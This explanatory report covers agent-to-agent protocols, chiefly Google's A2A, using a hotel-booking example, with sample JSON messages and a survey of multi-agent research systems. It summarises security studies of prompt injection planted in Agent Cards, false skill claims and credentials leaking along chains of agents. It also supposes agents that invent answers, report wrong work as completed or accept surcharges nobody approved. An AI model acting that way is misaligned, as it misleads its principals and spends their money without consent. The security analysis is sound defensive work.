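# When AI agents should deal with other agents instead of people: protocols, outcomes and oversight

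## What an agent-to-agent interface is and what it replaces

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, sending messages and taking actions. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and deals with a counterpart, which may be a person or another agent. In an agent-to-agent exchange, two or more agents trade messages, and no person writes or approves the individual messages. An agent-to-agent interface is whatever makes such an exchange possible. It usually consists of an address where one organisation's agent accepts messages from outside and a protocol, which is a shared set of rules for forming, addressing and answering them.

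An exchange is agent-to-agent when no person takes part in it as it happens, whatever wording the agents use. Two agents can write to each other in plain English that a hotel clerk could follow, and the exchange still counts if the clerk reads it only afterwards or never. It doesn't count if an assistant drafts an email for its principal to check and send, even if an agent answers.

Agents also call ordinary software through APIs (application programming interfaces), which accept only requests their designers defined in advance. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), a protocol for tool calls needs a structured way to invoke the tool and reach its data, while a protocol for messages between agents needs to support negotiation, delegation and several turns of coordination. In practice the distinction can be unclear, since a company can put a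 language model behind an API or a simple script behind an agent's address.

### Four ways to move a hotel booking

Suppose a traveller has booked a two-night stay in March. Her meeting is postponed by a week, so she asks her assistant, an agent that works only for her, to move the stay.

The assistant can phone or write to the hotel and deal with a clerk. They need almost nothing beforehand beyond a booking reference and a common language, and the assistant can make requests as specific as the traveller likes. It could ask for the same room if possible, or otherwise a quiet one, and ask the hotel to waive the change fee for a regular guest. A competent clerk notices when the assistant has mixed up two bookings and asks about it. However, this takes up the clerk's time and makes the traveller wait, which is presumably why booking companies keep this route for when others fail. Expedia TAAP's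 *Modifying a property booking*, a help page for human travel agents, directs them to a support team only when the "Modify" button is missing or broken.

That button belongs to the website route, where the customer opens the list of trips, chooses the booking and clicks. An assistant can do the same with a model that reads the screen and controls the pointer. The hotel can use the pages it already has for people, but the assistant can request only what the form allows. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, give the example of caterers, who sell highly customised menus but often put only a basic contact form online and sort out the rest by hand. They add that companies that live on advertising may not welcome visitors who never look at the advertisements. The site will reject an impossible date but won't catch a click on the wrong week, which the traveller may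 not notice unless she reads the confirmation email. The running costs are the computing needed to interpret each page and repairs whenever the hotel redesigns its site.

An API needs the most agreement in advance. In *Modify an order*, part of Booking.com's documentation for developers, a change of stay requires the order's ID, the reservation's ID, a type that is either "dates" or "room", and an object containing the change. Some developers can also use a preview function that checks and prices the change before anyone commits to it. Expedia Group's *Hard Change* describes a similar service for changing dates, room type and number of guests, but only before the stay, only for single-room bookings on rooms that Expedia itself has contracted, and only for new dates within a year of the old ones. A traveller who booked two rooms still has to go through a clerk. Travelport, another supplier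 of booking software, can change the dates only if the hotel's side allows it, and the price typically changes too. Once the connection exists, each request costs very little. The software rejects malformed requests and many impossible ones, but it accepts a well-formed request for the wrong week, and it has no field for a quiet room or a waived fee.

The fourth route is a message to an agent that the hotel runs. The two sides have to agree on how to find and identify each other and on the outer form of a message, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) supplies these. They don't have to agree on what a message may ask for, so the assistant can ask about the quiet room and the fee, and the hotel's agent can offer a cheaper room from the Tuesday.

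The same freedom also allows errors. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a message in which a travel agent asks a booking agent to book a flight. The booking agent can parse the message perfectly, but the protocol doesn't define the meaning of the ordinary language inside, so the agent's model has to interpret it. Similarly, a hotel's agent that receives "Move it to next Friday" on a Wednesday could take it to mean either of two dates. A clerk would probably check which one was meant. The agent may check too, but the protocol doesn't require it to, and no person is watching. If it picks the wrong date, the mistake surfaces when somebody reads the confirmation or the log, or when the traveller arrives at the hotel. Both sides also pay to run a model for every turn of the exchange, and somebody pays to fix whatever the models misread.

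Nobody seems to have published the price of one such change by all four routes, so this comparison is qualitative. For the simple case (same room, a week later), the API looks like by far the best choice, especially with a preview, because free-form messages would add little beyond a risk of misunderstanding. The fourth route becomes worth considering when the request does not fit the fields or the parties have something to trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two assistants want the same accommodation on the same date and approach it through a third agent. One principal cares most about the beach, the other about public transport. One assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it spends on something its own principal wants more. A form with two date fields cannot support that trade, though a purpose-built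 auction might.

So far, hotels have mostly given AI assistants access to tools. *AI and Hotel Distribution in 2026* (The Hotel Blueprint, 2026), a trade recap, highlights the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an assistant query another company's system for live information such as room availability. In January 2026 the hotel group Accor launched an app inside ChatGPT that shows rooms and rates, then sends the guest to Accor's own platform to book, so Accor keeps the sale, the payment and the guest data. *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Radisson and Motel 6 followed in July with apps that also stop before payment. It cites Accenture research in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy for them. In August, Google began a limited US test of hotel booking by agents, according to *Google confirms Agentic hotel booking testing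 as Booking Holdings consolidates B2B units* (Corry, 2026).

Organisations announce an agent under A2A in a public file called an "agent card", but the card can lead to a tool instead. Lane (2026), in *Booking.com Announces Its MCP Server In An A2A Card*, counted 934 valid cards and found that Booking.com's points to its MCP server. The number of cards is therefore a poor guide to how many agents are conversing.

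### The economic argument for agents on both sides

Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research make the best-known case for going further, in an essay that ran in a version in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2026. They start from the effort of explaining oneself. A woman who is unhappy with her tax preparer may stay anyway, because she would have to explain her whole financial situation to a new one. Businesses have tried to reduce this effort with online forms and voicemail menus, but these often just move the work to the customer. They argue that if every consumer had an assistant agent that knew her circumstances and preferences, and every business had a service agent that could respond to it, explaining and switching would take little effort. Consumers could then consider many more suppliers, and suppliers would have to compete harder for them.

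Platforms such as Expedia and Amazon would be less important in that world, since part of what they sell is a standard way for buyers and sellers to communicate. Rothschild and colleagues expect people to still want trusted recommendations, insurance and dispute resolution, so the platforms might survive, but they would earn less from these services because customers could easily leave.

This argument has no measurements behind it, and the tax example only partly supports it. The woman's own agent spares her the explanations, and it could do that just as well by handing the same file to a human tax preparer or filling in a form. An agent on the preparer's side becomes useful if assistants can send detailed enquiries to fifty preparers at once, because no human office could properly answer all the enquiries it would receive. Having agents on both sides should therefore help most where requests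 are numerous and detailed and most of them come to nothing. The difficulty of switching may also move from the preparer to the assistant, since an assistant that holds years of someone's finances may be harder to leave than any tax preparer was.

The essay's central distinction is between "unscripted" and "unrestricted" exchange. Unscripted exchange is technical and means that agents can put requests in their own terms instead of choosing from a permitted list. Rothschild and colleagues never define its opposite, but web forms and voicemail menus are obvious examples, and APIs also count. Exchange is unrestricted when market rules let any agent deal with any other. Better models and protocols can make exchange unscripted without making it unrestricted, so an assistant could be able to talk to a hotel's agent and still have no permission to reach it.

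The essay therefore warns about "agentic walled gardens", closed networks in which the company that supplies the assistant decides which service agents it can reach. Its early example is Meta, which in March 2025 gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach. The owner of a closed network can filter out fraudulent agents, guarantee a minimum of quality and insure users against an agent's mistakes. But the owner can also charge heavily for access, as app stores do, and so take much of what consumers gain from having less to explain. The alternative, an open "web of agents", would need companies and governments to agree on standards and on how to establish trust between strangers.

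Hotels are hedging between the two. O'Neill (2026), in *Marriott Begins Rollout of AI Trip Planner on Site and App*, describes Marriott as building its own closed platform while buying space on other companies' platforms, because no travel company yet knows where customers will begin their searches. Lee (2026), in *Amadeus’ New AI Tools Are Part of a Bigger Hotel Booking Plan*, reports that Amadeus, whose reservation network connects hotels with travel sellers, wants to help set the rules for how agents find, price, change and pay for a stay.

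### Contract Net, KQML and FIPA-ACL

Programs were negotiating over tasks long before language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way to hand out work without a central controller, using a simulated network of computers that mapped vehicle traffic from scattered sensors. A computer with a task, the manager, broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task, states who is eligible, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them; the manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. In Smith's sample messages, computer 25 requests sensor data from a certain area, computer 42 replies with its position and three sensors, and the award names the two it must use. The sensor computers rank managers by how close they are, while the manager ranks bids to get a good spread of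 sensors. Bids are binding, and if a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. This exchange is agent-to-agent but scripted, with a fixed set of message types and a vocabulary that the user has to write for each new domain. Smith's computers were also working on one shared problem, so a bidder had no reason to exaggerate its sensors.

The next generation aimed at a general language. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US defence research programme that began around 1990, and FIPA-ACL came later in the decade from an industry standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both build on speech act theory, which holds that to say something is to perform an action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives an example from football, where saying "foul" makes it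 a foul only if the referee says it. Each message therefore carries a label for the act it performs. In an example from Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *Agent Communication Languages*, one agent sends an "ask-one" about the price of IBM shares and gets back a "tell" with the figure 14. The formal definitions of these labels caused problems because they referred to the agents' beliefs and intentions. Under FIPA-ACL, an agent may "inform" another of a proposition only if it believes the proposition, does not already believe that the other has any knowledge of whether it is true, and intends the other to come to believe it. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a hotel's agent from repeating an agreed date to close the conversation. Nor can an outsider check compliance, because most programs contain nothing that plainly counts as a belief; Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*,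 calls compliance "impossible" on this approach. Labrou and colleagues found that the logics behind the definitions were often impossible to compute or had no efficient implementation, and that programmers mostly followed their own intuition about what a message meant. KQML did find users outside the group that made it, but its versions generally could not work together. As of spring 1998, no published, deployed system claimed to use FIPA-ACL. Labrou and colleagues judged that programmers missed formal meaning less than they missed basic infrastructure, such as a standard service where an agent could register and find others.

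A2A and MCP reverse those priorities. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes them as running over ordinary web technology, giving agents a simple way to publish what they offer, and leaving a language model to interpret the descriptions. That makes them far easier to adopt, but it is no easier than it was in 1999 to verify whether two agents have understood each other.

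### Four measures

Four measures allow a fair comparison between agent-to-agent exchange and the routes it would replace.

The first thing to measure is whether the principal, in this case a traveller, got the dates and room she wanted, and at what price, compared with what a clerk or an API would have given her. When the price is negotiable, the measure is the surplus (the most the buyer would pay minus the least the seller would accept) and how the two sides divide it. An average can hide the fact that one party did badly. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that the more capable of two negotiating assistants tends to get its user the better deal.

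Measures of time and cost have to include both sides and the people behind them. If an exchange takes four seconds and a receptionist then spends twenty minutes undoing it, the total should include those twenty minutes.

Whether anyone catches an error depends largely on when they get the chance to see it. People can catch it before the commitment if they see a preview, but only afterwards if they get a confirmation email. Tomašev and colleagues expect people will often be unable to supervise in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They conclude that the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

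Last, somebody has to take responsibility for the errors that get through. A hotel is usually responsible for what its clerk promised, and because Accor keeps the sale and the payment, there is little doubt about who sold the room. It is much less clear who pays when the hotel's agent agrees to waive a fee without the hotel's authorisation.

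## The Agent2Agent protocol, step by step

Before the traveller's assistant can discuss a quiet room with the hotel's agent, it has to find that agent, get permission to use it and send a request in a format the hotel's agent can process. Google launched Agent2Agent in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could do this without custom software for every pair. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, calls the agent that makes a request the client and the agent that receives it the server.

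The protocol has five main objects. An Agent Card is a file in which an organisation describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A Task is one unit of work, with its own ID and a status that changes as the work proceeds. A Message is a single turn of communication from one side to the other. An Artifact is something the task produces, such as a report or a booking confirmation. Messages and Artifacts consist of Parts, and each Part holds exactly one of four things: text, the contents of a file, a link to a file, or structured data that a program can read field by field.

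A2A connects one client to one server at a time. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) contrasts this with the BCS protocol, which coordinates its participants through a central service. A2A also has no equivalent of the bids in Smith's Contract Net, so an assistant that wants offers from ten hotels has to open ten conversations.

### One booking change in full

The assistant first needs the hotel's Agent Card. It can request a file called agent-card.json from a standard place on the hotel's web domain, search a catalogue of agents, or use an address that its developer entered in advance. A shortened card might look like this:

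```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Hotel Reservations",
  "description": "Changes and cancels bookings at the Harbour Hotel.",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
  "skills": [{
    "id": "change-stay",
    "name": "Change a stay",
    "description": "Moves a booking and discusses room requests.",
    "tags": ["booking", "dates"]
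  }]
}
```

Each interface on a real card also has a web address. The protocol offers three standard ways of packaging the same messages, and the assistant uses the first one on the hotel's list that it supports. The descriptions are ordinary prose, which the assistant's language model reads to judge whether the hotel's agent can help.

A card can also list ways of logging in, such as an API key or OAuth 2.0, a common web standard that gives one service access to a user's account without the user's password. The assistant gets its credential outside A2A. For example, the traveller might sign in to the hotel's site once and approve the connection. The assistant then sends the credential with every request, separately from the message itself, and the hotel's server has to check it each time. The protocol makes login optional, so a hotel could let anyone message its agent.

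The assistant can now send its request:

```json
{"message": {
  "messageId": "m-1",
  "parts": [{"text": "Please move booking HH-2093 from 9 March to 16 March, still two nights. A quiet room if possible. Could you waive the change fee?"}]
}}
```

Every message also has a role field, which is set to "user" when the message comes from the client. The label is misleading because a person may not have written the message.

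The hotel's agent could reply with a single Message, which would suit a question about breakfast. A booking change takes longer, so it creates a Task. By default the assistant's call then stays open until the task ends or pauses. In this case the agent finds that it needs a decision, so it pauses the task:

```json
{"task": {
  "id": "t-58",
  "contextId": "c-7",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
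    "message": {"parts": [{"text": "We can waive the fee. The only quiet room costs 15 euros more per night. Would you like it, or a street-side room at the old price?"}]}
  }
}}
```

The context ID groups tasks and messages that belong to the same conversation. To continue, the assistant replies with the ID of the paused task:

```json
{"message": {
  "messageId": "m-2",
  "taskId": "t-58",
  "parts": [{"text": "The quiet room, please."}]
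}}
```

If the assistant sends this reply as a streaming request, the hotel's server first returns the task as it stands and then sends updates as they happen:

```json
{"statusUpdate": {"taskId": "t-58", "contextId": "c-7",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}}}

{"artifactUpdate": {"taskId": "t-58", "contextId": "c-7",
  "artifact": {"artifactId": "a-1", "parts": [{"data": {
    "booking": "HH-2093", "arrival": "2027-03-16", "nights": 2,
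    "extraPerNight": 15, "changeFee": 0}}]}}}

{"statusUpdate": {"taskId": "t-58", "contextId": "c-7",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"}}}
```

The Artifact is the result, and the stream closes after the last update. For a job that takes hours, the assistant could instead check the status periodically or give the hotel's server an address for sending updates.

If the connection drops and the assistant resends its request, the hotel's agent may use the message ID to recognise the duplicate, but the protocol doesn't require it to. Repeating a request to move a booking to a fixed date does little harm, but repeating a request for a new booking could reserve two rooms. The assistant can ask to cancel a task, but the cancellation may not arrive in time.

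### Task states and the return of a person

A task can be in one of nine states.

| State | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Active |
| Working | The agent is carrying it out | Active |
| Input required | The agent needs more information from the client | Paused |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Paused |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully | Final |
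| Failed | The task has ended in an error | Final |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | Final |
| Rejected | The agent has declined the task | Final |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | None |

A task in a final state accepts no more messages, so a traveller who changes her mind the next day needs a new task, though it can belong to the same conversation.

A person can rejoin the exchange during either of the two paused states. "Input required" suits a question of preference, such as whether a quiet room is worth 15 euros a night. "Authorisation required" covers access to another system and a person's approval before the agent does something destructive. The agent normally has to explain what it needs, and the client can then supply it, dispute it, refuse, or pass the question to somebody else. The hotel's agent can also ask people on its own side. If only the duty manager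 can waive a fee, the agent can write to her directly, and the assistant will see only a task in progress.

However, neither state guarantees that a person takes part. The specification allows a client to get authorisation from "another human, agent, or service", and the assistant can answer a request for "user input" by itself. If nobody has told it what to do about surcharges, it may choose the more expensive room. Whoever designs or configures the assistant, not A2A, determines whether the traveller hears about the pause.

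Longer chains make the pause harder to use well. Suppose the assistant had asked a travel agency's agent, which then asked the hotel's. A request for authorisation can pass back along the chain, with each agent pausing its own task, until it reaches the traveller. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 1.0, points out that the protocol doesn't carry the originator's identity back with the request. The request would appear to come from the traveller's own assistant, and A2A would give her no way to find out which agent wanted her credential or why. The paper also notes that the protocol sets no time limit on a pause, so if the traveller is asleep, the task could wait until the room is no longer available.

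The specification recommends sending a credential directly to the agent that needs it over a separate secure channel, because otherwise every agent in the chain might be able to read it. Ghumare (2026) adds in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that entering the "authorisation required" state does not authorise anything, and that a credential supplied during one pause should not automatically cover later requests on the same task.

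### Opaque execution and the contrast with MCP

A2A lets agents cooperate based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without showing each other their reasoning, plans or tools. This is called opaque execution in the specification. A hotel can therefore take part without revealing its pricing rules, and the traveller's assistant doesn't have to reveal that she would have paid 40 euros more. Agents that bargain for different people probably need at least this much privacy.

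The drawback is that neither side can check how the other arrived at an answer. If the hotel's agent reports that the quiet rooms are full, it may have searched the reservation system, misread the result or made the answer up, and the assistant receives the same sentence in all three cases. Someone phoning the hotel can't check how a human clerk arrived at an answer either. The hotel can still inspect its own agent's logs, because A2A limits only what one side has to show the other. But anyone trying to reconstruct a disputed booking would need both companies to cooperate.

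The record that the two sides share can also be incomplete. The server's agent determines which messages stay in a task's history, and messages from before the task existed may not be included. A client that loses its connection can miss updates. Under the specification, developers should therefore deliver results as Artifacts and not rely on messages for critical information. If the hotel's agent offers to waive the fee in a message and the final Artifact has no field for it, the offer might be missing from the hotel's record a month later, so a prudent assistant would keep its own copy.

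MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, instead connects an agent to tools and data. An MCP server can offer functions for the agent to call, data to read and templates to reuse. To change a booking, an assistant can write to the hotel's agent over A2A, and the hotel's agent can use MCP to search the reservation database. The assistant sees only the A2A exchange. According to Ghumare, developers already complain that each layer keeps separate records, although A2A's task and context IDs make the A2A part traceable.

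How much the caller delegates distinguishes A2A from MCP more dependably than trust does. When an agent calls an MCP tool, it picks the function and fills in the fields, so its own log records exactly what it asked for. With A2A, it can hand over a goal and let the other agent choose the steps. Lotfi and colleagues base the distinction on trust. They describe an MCP server as a subordinate under the full control of the application that uses it, and the agent at the other end of an A2A connection as an autonomous peer. That is a fair description of a tool on a company's own computers, but it doesn't fit the MCP server that Booking.com runs for outsiders, because an assistant that queries it can't see what Booking.com does with the data.

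### What a signed Agent Card proves

An organisation can choose to sign its Agent Card. It first puts the contents into a standard order and layout, so that the same card always produces the same string of characters. It then uses a private key to compute a signature from that string. The client repeats the first step and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a skill or changed the address since the card was signed.

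A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this card, but not that the key belongs to the hotel. The signature can include directions to the public key, so an impostor could publish its own card and key with a valid signature. The client needs some independent reason to connect the key with the hotel. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", which is true only if the client already has that reason. Ghumare makes the narrower claim that signing protects the card's integrity, and notes that the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

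A signature also does not show that the card's contents are true. The publisher writes the list of skills, so a dishonest agent could advertise expertise in medical records, collect the records and return invented results without breaking the protocol's rules. Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent bodies sign statements about particular skills, and that clients require such a statement before delegating sensitive work. They acknowledge that these statements would not guarantee how the agent behaves once it is running.

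The wording of a card can itself be an attack, because the client's model reads the card before the two agents exchange any messages. The usual method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a message or document so that an agent treats it as an instruction. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators reviewed the cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. A card for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein said in its advertising that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for such tools, which is closer to pushy marketing than to theft. Serious attacks through public cards seem rare so far, although the annotators judged only the text and did not test how the agents behaved.

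Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tested language models as screeners. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and about 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also nearly half of the benign cards, so an assistant that relied on it would turn away many honest hotels. These results suggest that screening can help, but a company has to test the model it plans to use.

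### Harm within the rules

Lotfi and colleagues asked whether an agent could still do harm if everyone followed all the rules of version 1.0 and switched on every optional safeguard. With the help of language models, they broke the specification into 929 statements and used these to map an exchange as 37 states and 76 transitions. They searched the map for routes to a security failure and found 16 candidates. A manual expert review confirmed 11, rejected four and removed one as a duplicate.

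The 11 weaknesses include false skill claims and the loss of identity along a chain. Another is that the protocol ties each task to the client that created it but does not specify who owns the wider conversation, so one client's information could leak into the answers that another receives. The specification could be read as requiring servers to check authorisation on every request, but Lotfi and colleagues read the binding rules as covering tasks only, and this ambiguity is a problem for a standard. They reported the possible leak and the loss of identity to the project's maintainers, and the steering committee is working with them on changes.

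The study examined the rules and did not attack any running service, so it gives no estimate of how many real agents are vulnerable. A careful hotel could add the missing checks itself, but the assistant has no standard way to tell from the card whether the hotel has added them.

### Governance and adoption

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects, in June 2025. AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after MCP. The Linux Foundation hosts this newer body, so A2A remains under its umbrella.

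The most widely advertised measure of adoption is the number of supporting organisations. The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that this had grown in a year from more than 50 to more than 150. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gave the same figure in August. Developers had marked the project as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub about 22,000 times by April, and about 25,000 times by August, according to Ghumare. These numbers indicate interest, but an organisation can support a standard without sending any messages through it.

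There is some evidence that companies are using A2A. Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers run A2A agents on their cloud platforms. Huawei uses the protocol to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones' operating system, to agents inside individual apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers so that people can start messages and calls through them. The Agentic AI Foundation also mentions production use in finance and supply chains, but neither foundation reports how many tasks pass through A2A or how they turn out.

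Independent counts are much smaller. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents and found that 20 supported MCP and six, all enterprise platforms, supported A2A. The 310 public cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found amount to about one for every 116,000 domains. Lane, as the previous section noted, counted 934. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because Guirao Aguilera and colleagues accepted only cards with all the fields that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude many older ones. Both searches also miss agents that companies use privately, which may well account for much business use. The low counts therefore don't refute the foundations' claims about production, but they suggest that the open "web of agents" that Rothschild and colleagues hope for, in which any assistant can approach any business, has barely begun.

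### What a shared protocol settles

The foundations' main claim is that A2A lets agents work together regardless of their software or supplier. Developers previously had to write a new connection for each pair of systems. Now an assistant with one A2A library can open a conversation with any hotel that publishes a compatible card and grants it access. Nobody appears to have measured how much work this saves.

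The message format is only partly settled. Version 1.0 changed the layout of messages and cards so much that programs written for version 0.3 could no longer read them. A server can support both versions if its developers add that support, and it must treat a request without a version number as 0.3. The official JavaScript library reached general release for 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification. Corti's *A2A Protocol*, a page of product documentation, warns that the company's "v1" service uses A2A 0.3. Two products can therefore both advertise A2A and fail to exchange a message, though such mismatches usually produce an error that somebody can fix.

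Misunderstandings about content are less visible. The Linux Foundation credits A2A with a "common semantic model", but in the same announcement Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls it "the syntactic layer" and hopes for richer semantics later. Muscariello's description is more accurate for most of what agents discuss. A2A defines what task states such as "completed" mean, but the skills on a card and much of what the agents then write to each other are free text, without the labels that FIPA-ACL required. When the hotel's agent writes "We can waive the fee", A2A doesn't show whether the sentence is a firm promise, a guess about hotel policy or an opening offer.

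The "completed" status is also only the server's own report. The hotel's agent can move the wrong booking, issue a well-formed Artifact and mark the task completed. To catch the error, the assistant has to compare the Artifact with the original request or, better, look up the booking another way, such as through the hotel's API.

The sender's authority is just as uncertain. A login can identify the calling system, but A2A has no standard field for what a principal has allowed its agent to agree to. So the assistant can't tell whether the hotel lets its agent waive fees, and the hotel can't tell whether the traveller approved an extra 30 euros. For purchases, Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a separate Agent Payments Protocol that runs alongside A2A and records the buyer's consent. A waived fee or a promised quiet room involves no payment, so the two sides would need another way to establish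 whether the agent was allowed to offer it.

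## One agent delegating to others inside a single product

A company can also run several agents inside one product, all for the same principal. A lead agent divides the task among subagents, which report back to it. This avoids most of the difficulties with A2A, because the lead agent starts the subagents itself and doesn't have to find them, log in or work out whose interests they serve. The company can also keep all the messages in one log. It is less obvious that a team does the job better than one agent with the same tools.

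### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the design of the Research feature in its assistant, Claude. When a user asks a question, the lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan in a separate memory. The plan could otherwise be lost, because the agent's context window, the text a model can take in at once, holds 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and the system cuts off anything beyond that.

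The lead agent then creates subagents, each with its own context window. A subagent searches the web, evaluates the results, searches again and returns its findings, leaving out most of what it read. The lead agent combines the findings and can send out more subagents if something is missing. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the user receives the report.

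Each subagent works from a written brief that states the objective, the form of the output, the tools to use and the boundaries of the task. Lecture slides from UT Austin, which credit Anthropic's article, give the example of a subagent that must find out why a PDF schedule is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix. It can search two folders but not edit anything, and it must stop after 12 minutes or once it has one testable cause.

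On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. According to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, an article in the newsletter The AI Engineer, the index has 65 information technology companies. Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, according to the same article, and working in parallel cut research time by up to 90%.

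Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team costs nearly four times as much as a single agent. The extra tokens may explain much of the team's gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic didn't report how well the single agent would have done with as many tokens as the team, so the 90.2% gain doesn't show how much dividing the work contributed.

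### Cognition's objection and its later revision

Also in June 2025, Walden Yan published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes Devin, an agent that writes software. Yan objected that a subagent receives its own brief but not the decisions other agents have already made. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan wanted agents to share the full record of their work, not just individual messages.

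In jxnl.co's interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gives the example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. If one subagent makes the background and another makes the bird, each has to choose a visual style without knowing the other's choice, so the parts can look wrong together even if both subagents follow their instructions. The lead agent could specify the style in advance, but it would also have to anticipate every other choice that matters, such as how fast the bird falls.

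The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's essay suggests. Anthropic's article also warned against using teams when agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and it said this applies to most coding. Agents can look up the board members of different companies independently, but the parts of a program they write have to fit together.

Sharing full records can also backfire. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a coding session in which parallel subagents took about 12 minutes to do work that would otherwise have taken about 25, but one subagent's full transcript flooded the lead agent's context. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, concludes that subagents are useful mainly because they keep material out of the lead agent's context, and that speed matters less. This is one incident, but it suggests a compromise in which the subagent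 sends a short report and the lead agent can open the full record if it needs to.

Cognition has since built a similar system. Its March 2026 announcement, *Devin can now Manage Devins*, describes a coordinating Devin that assigns work to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. The coordinator can read their complete records, correct them midway or stop them. Cognition mostly suggests using it for jobs that split cleanly, such as testing every page of a website or checking every software package for security holes.

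In April 2026, Yan revised the original advice on Cognition's blog, writing that "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Many agents can read, search and criticise, but only one should make the changes. The managed Devins don't obviously follow this rule, since Cognition also suggests using them to rewrite different parts of a program in parallel. The rule presumably means that no two agents should change the same piece of code.

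ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* summarises Yan's results, in which a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), 58% of them severe. gu-log, a blog that also covered the article, notes that the reviewer starts with a clean context. The missing context probably helps here, because a reviewer that hasn't read the author's reasoning is less likely to repeat its mistakes. Cognition's figures don't show how many of the same bugs the author would have found by checking its own work. According to ZenML, Cognition also has teams working on week-long tasks, but training models to delegate and communicate well remains difficult.

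Anthropic's later advice is close to Yan's. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to its coding agent, recommends parallel subagents for independent tasks and tells users to specify the scope and the output they want. The product's documentation also recommends subagents for keeping exploration out of the main conversation and for moving simple work to cheaper models. One built-in subagent can search a program but not change it. However, Anthropic also goes beyond isolated helpers by offering "agent teams", in which separate sessions send each other messages.

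### A comparison with equal budgets

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of using more computing. They gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and total amount of computing, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of those models on two more, making 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure.

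Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out work and checks the results, much as in Anthropic's design. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its members can also talk to each other.

These are the average success rates for a single agent and for a team with a lead agent:

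| Type of task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The finance tasks suited a team because agents could study a company's regulatory news, official filings and operations separately. A single agent had to go through these in turn and studied none of them in depth. The other three kinds of team also did at least 57% better than the single agent on these tasks.

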